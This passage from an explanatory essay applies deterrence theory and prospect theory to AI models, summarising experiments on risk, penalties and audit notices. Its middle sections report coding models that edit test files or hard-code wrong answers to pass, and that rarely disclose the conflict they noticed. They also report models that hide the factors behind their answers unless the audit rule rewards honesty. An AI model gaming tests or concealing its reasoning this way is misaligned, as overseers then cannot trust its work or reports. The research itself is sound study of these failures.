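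These estimates come from tests in which Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. An assistant that was free to calculate might come much closer to 10b.

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) judges prospect theory more favourably. He gave five models stories with three options each, which had the same average outcome but different levels of risk. Each story had a version about gains and a version about losses, and prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest tactic 86 per cent of the time when the team was behind and 1 per cent of the time when the score was level. In a story about changing careers, all five took fewer risks when facing a loss, contrary to the theory. Payne also gave two of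 the models purely mathematical versions, in which the framing made no difference.

Prospect theory may not be necessary to explain the result from the championship game. A team that trails by 15 points with two minutes left gains nothing from a tactic that only keeps the margin from growing, so a sensible coach would take risks. The riskiest tactic also had a 25 per cent chance of success, far above the probabilities at which rare penalties become a problem.

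### Penalties earlier in the conversation

A model can also learn the odds from outcomes it sees during a conversation. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave models and people a task like the earlier two-button experiments. Each made 100 choices between an option that always gave 0 points and one that gave 1 point with probability 0.9 and took away 10 points otherwise. After each choice, they saw the outcomes of both options.

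If the second option is treated as a violation, the gain is b = 1, the chance of a penalty is p = 0.1, and the penalty is F = 11, because it cancels the gain and takes another 10 points. The expected penalty of 1.1 points exceeds the gain, so a risk-neutral person who had learned the odds would obey. People chose the violation 71 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, chose it 74 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model and on whether each prompt listed all the earlier outcomes or left them in the conversation.

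A taste for risk doesn't explain this. In another task, the risky option usually lost 1 point but occasionally gained 10, so its average payoff was slightly above zero. The models chose it 14 to 49 per cent of the time, and people chose it 28 per cent of the time. Both groups underweighted the rare outcome, whether it was good or bad.

The models and the people seem to have reached similar averages in different ways. In the first task, a rule that always picks the option that did better in the previous round matches 81 to 98 per cent of the models' choices, but only 67 per cent of people's. After losing 10 points, the models mostly chose the safe option in the next round, but this reaction had almost disappeared one round later. People showed the delayed reaction that Erev and Marx describe.

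In the earlier model of someone who recalls a few past cases, the language models behave roughly as if they recalled one case and people as if they recalled three. At p = 0.1, recalling one case leads to violations 90 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for recalling three. A system that reacts only to the last outcome complies at rate p for any penalty larger than the gain.

The prompt listed every past outcome, so the models could have compared averages, but they mostly didn't. A larger model that reasons before answering might well do so. Horowitz and Plonsky call for continual re-evaluation as models advance, and these two small models from 2024 are a poor guide to current ones.

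### Telling a model that someone will check

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether a notice about audits reduces cheating by models that write code. In each of 20 tasks, one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. A model counted as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote code that gave the wrong answer required by the faulty test. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards.

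Two Claude models never cheated, so the notice could not reduce their cheating. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of runs, a Qwen model in 69 per cent and a DeepSeek model in 65 per cent. The effect of the notice was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses.

This is weak evidence that models ignore detection. The notice said that a check was certain but mentioned no consequence, so it raised p to 1 and left F unspecified. Many models may also have misread the task. Ozer and Nti later ran 280 more episodes with seven models, adding one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and cheating stopped completely. However, confusion alone does not explain the cheating in the main experiment. The three models that cheated recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 95 per cent of cases but clearly disclosed it in only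 27 per cent.

Models can respond strongly to an audit rule when they see how it affects their score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. To check one report, an auditor changes that part of the question a few times, measures how often the answer changes, and deducts the squared difference between the reported influence and that frequency from the model's score.

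Suppose that changing a certain fact alters a model's answer half the time, and an auditor tries three changes. A model that truthfully reports 0.5 still loses 0.083 points on average, because three trials give a noisy estimate. If auditors check only the facts that the model reports as important, it can avoid this loss by reporting zero. If they choose facts at random, a model that reports zero loses 0.333 points per audit, four times as much as a truthful one. Zhang and colleagues prove that truthful reports earn the best expected score when the chance of an audit is positive and doesn't depend on the report.

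When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed. A model reading a real audit policy would usually have to work out the payoffs itself from a description of who gets checked, which is harder.

### Stable preferences, imitation or wording?

A stable attitude to risk should not change when the same odds and amounts are described in different words. To test this, Wang and colleagues first had each model choose between bets described in numbers and bets described in words, to find what probability it attached to phrases such as "unlikely". They then replaced the numbers in the lotteries with phrases of matching meaning. For most models, the curvature of the value function changed little, but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted considerably. Larger models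 shifted less, but their risk attitudes still varied with the wording.

The models' impatience was also unstable. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a standard questionnaire that asked them to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised their discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation, and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier set of answers. This difference suggests that the answers did not reflect a lasting preference.

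Some of the human-like answers are probably imitation. Bini and colleagues tried to correct models' biases by giving them a summary of prospect theory and telling them to avoid the mistakes it describes. The share of rational answers to three questions about the theory instead fell by 29 percentage points, perhaps because the models imitated the behaviour in the summary. In Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas, models chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when responding as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human impulses. A model trained on accounts of daycare fines could likewise reproduce the parents' behaviour without any calculation of its own.

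But imitation can't explain everything. The models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment reacted mainly to the last outcome, which people don't do. And the four large models didn't give the human answers to the question about a 0.001 chance, as they should have if they simply copied published findings, since that question has been in the literature since 1979.

Each model's tendency to treat rules as binding looks fairly stable. Across all the experiments in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, GPT-OSS-120B complied in 89 per cent of trials and GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 29 per cent. These differences matter when choosing a model, but they don't show how either one would respond if audits became rarer and fines larger. A model's stated intentions aren't enough to predict its behaviour either. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in the written dilemmas, yet it cheated in most of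 the coding tasks.

None of these experiments tests Becker's trade directly. A researcher could test it with the purchasing assistant by lowering the stated audit rate from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent while raising the fine from $9,600 to $4.8 million, which keeps the expected fine at $4,800. A model that multiplies the two numbers would comply equally often at every rate, while one that neglects small chances would stop complying once the rate was low enough. But the company would pay the fine and the model would lose nothing, so a larger fine could deter the model only if its training had led it to avoid losses for its employer.
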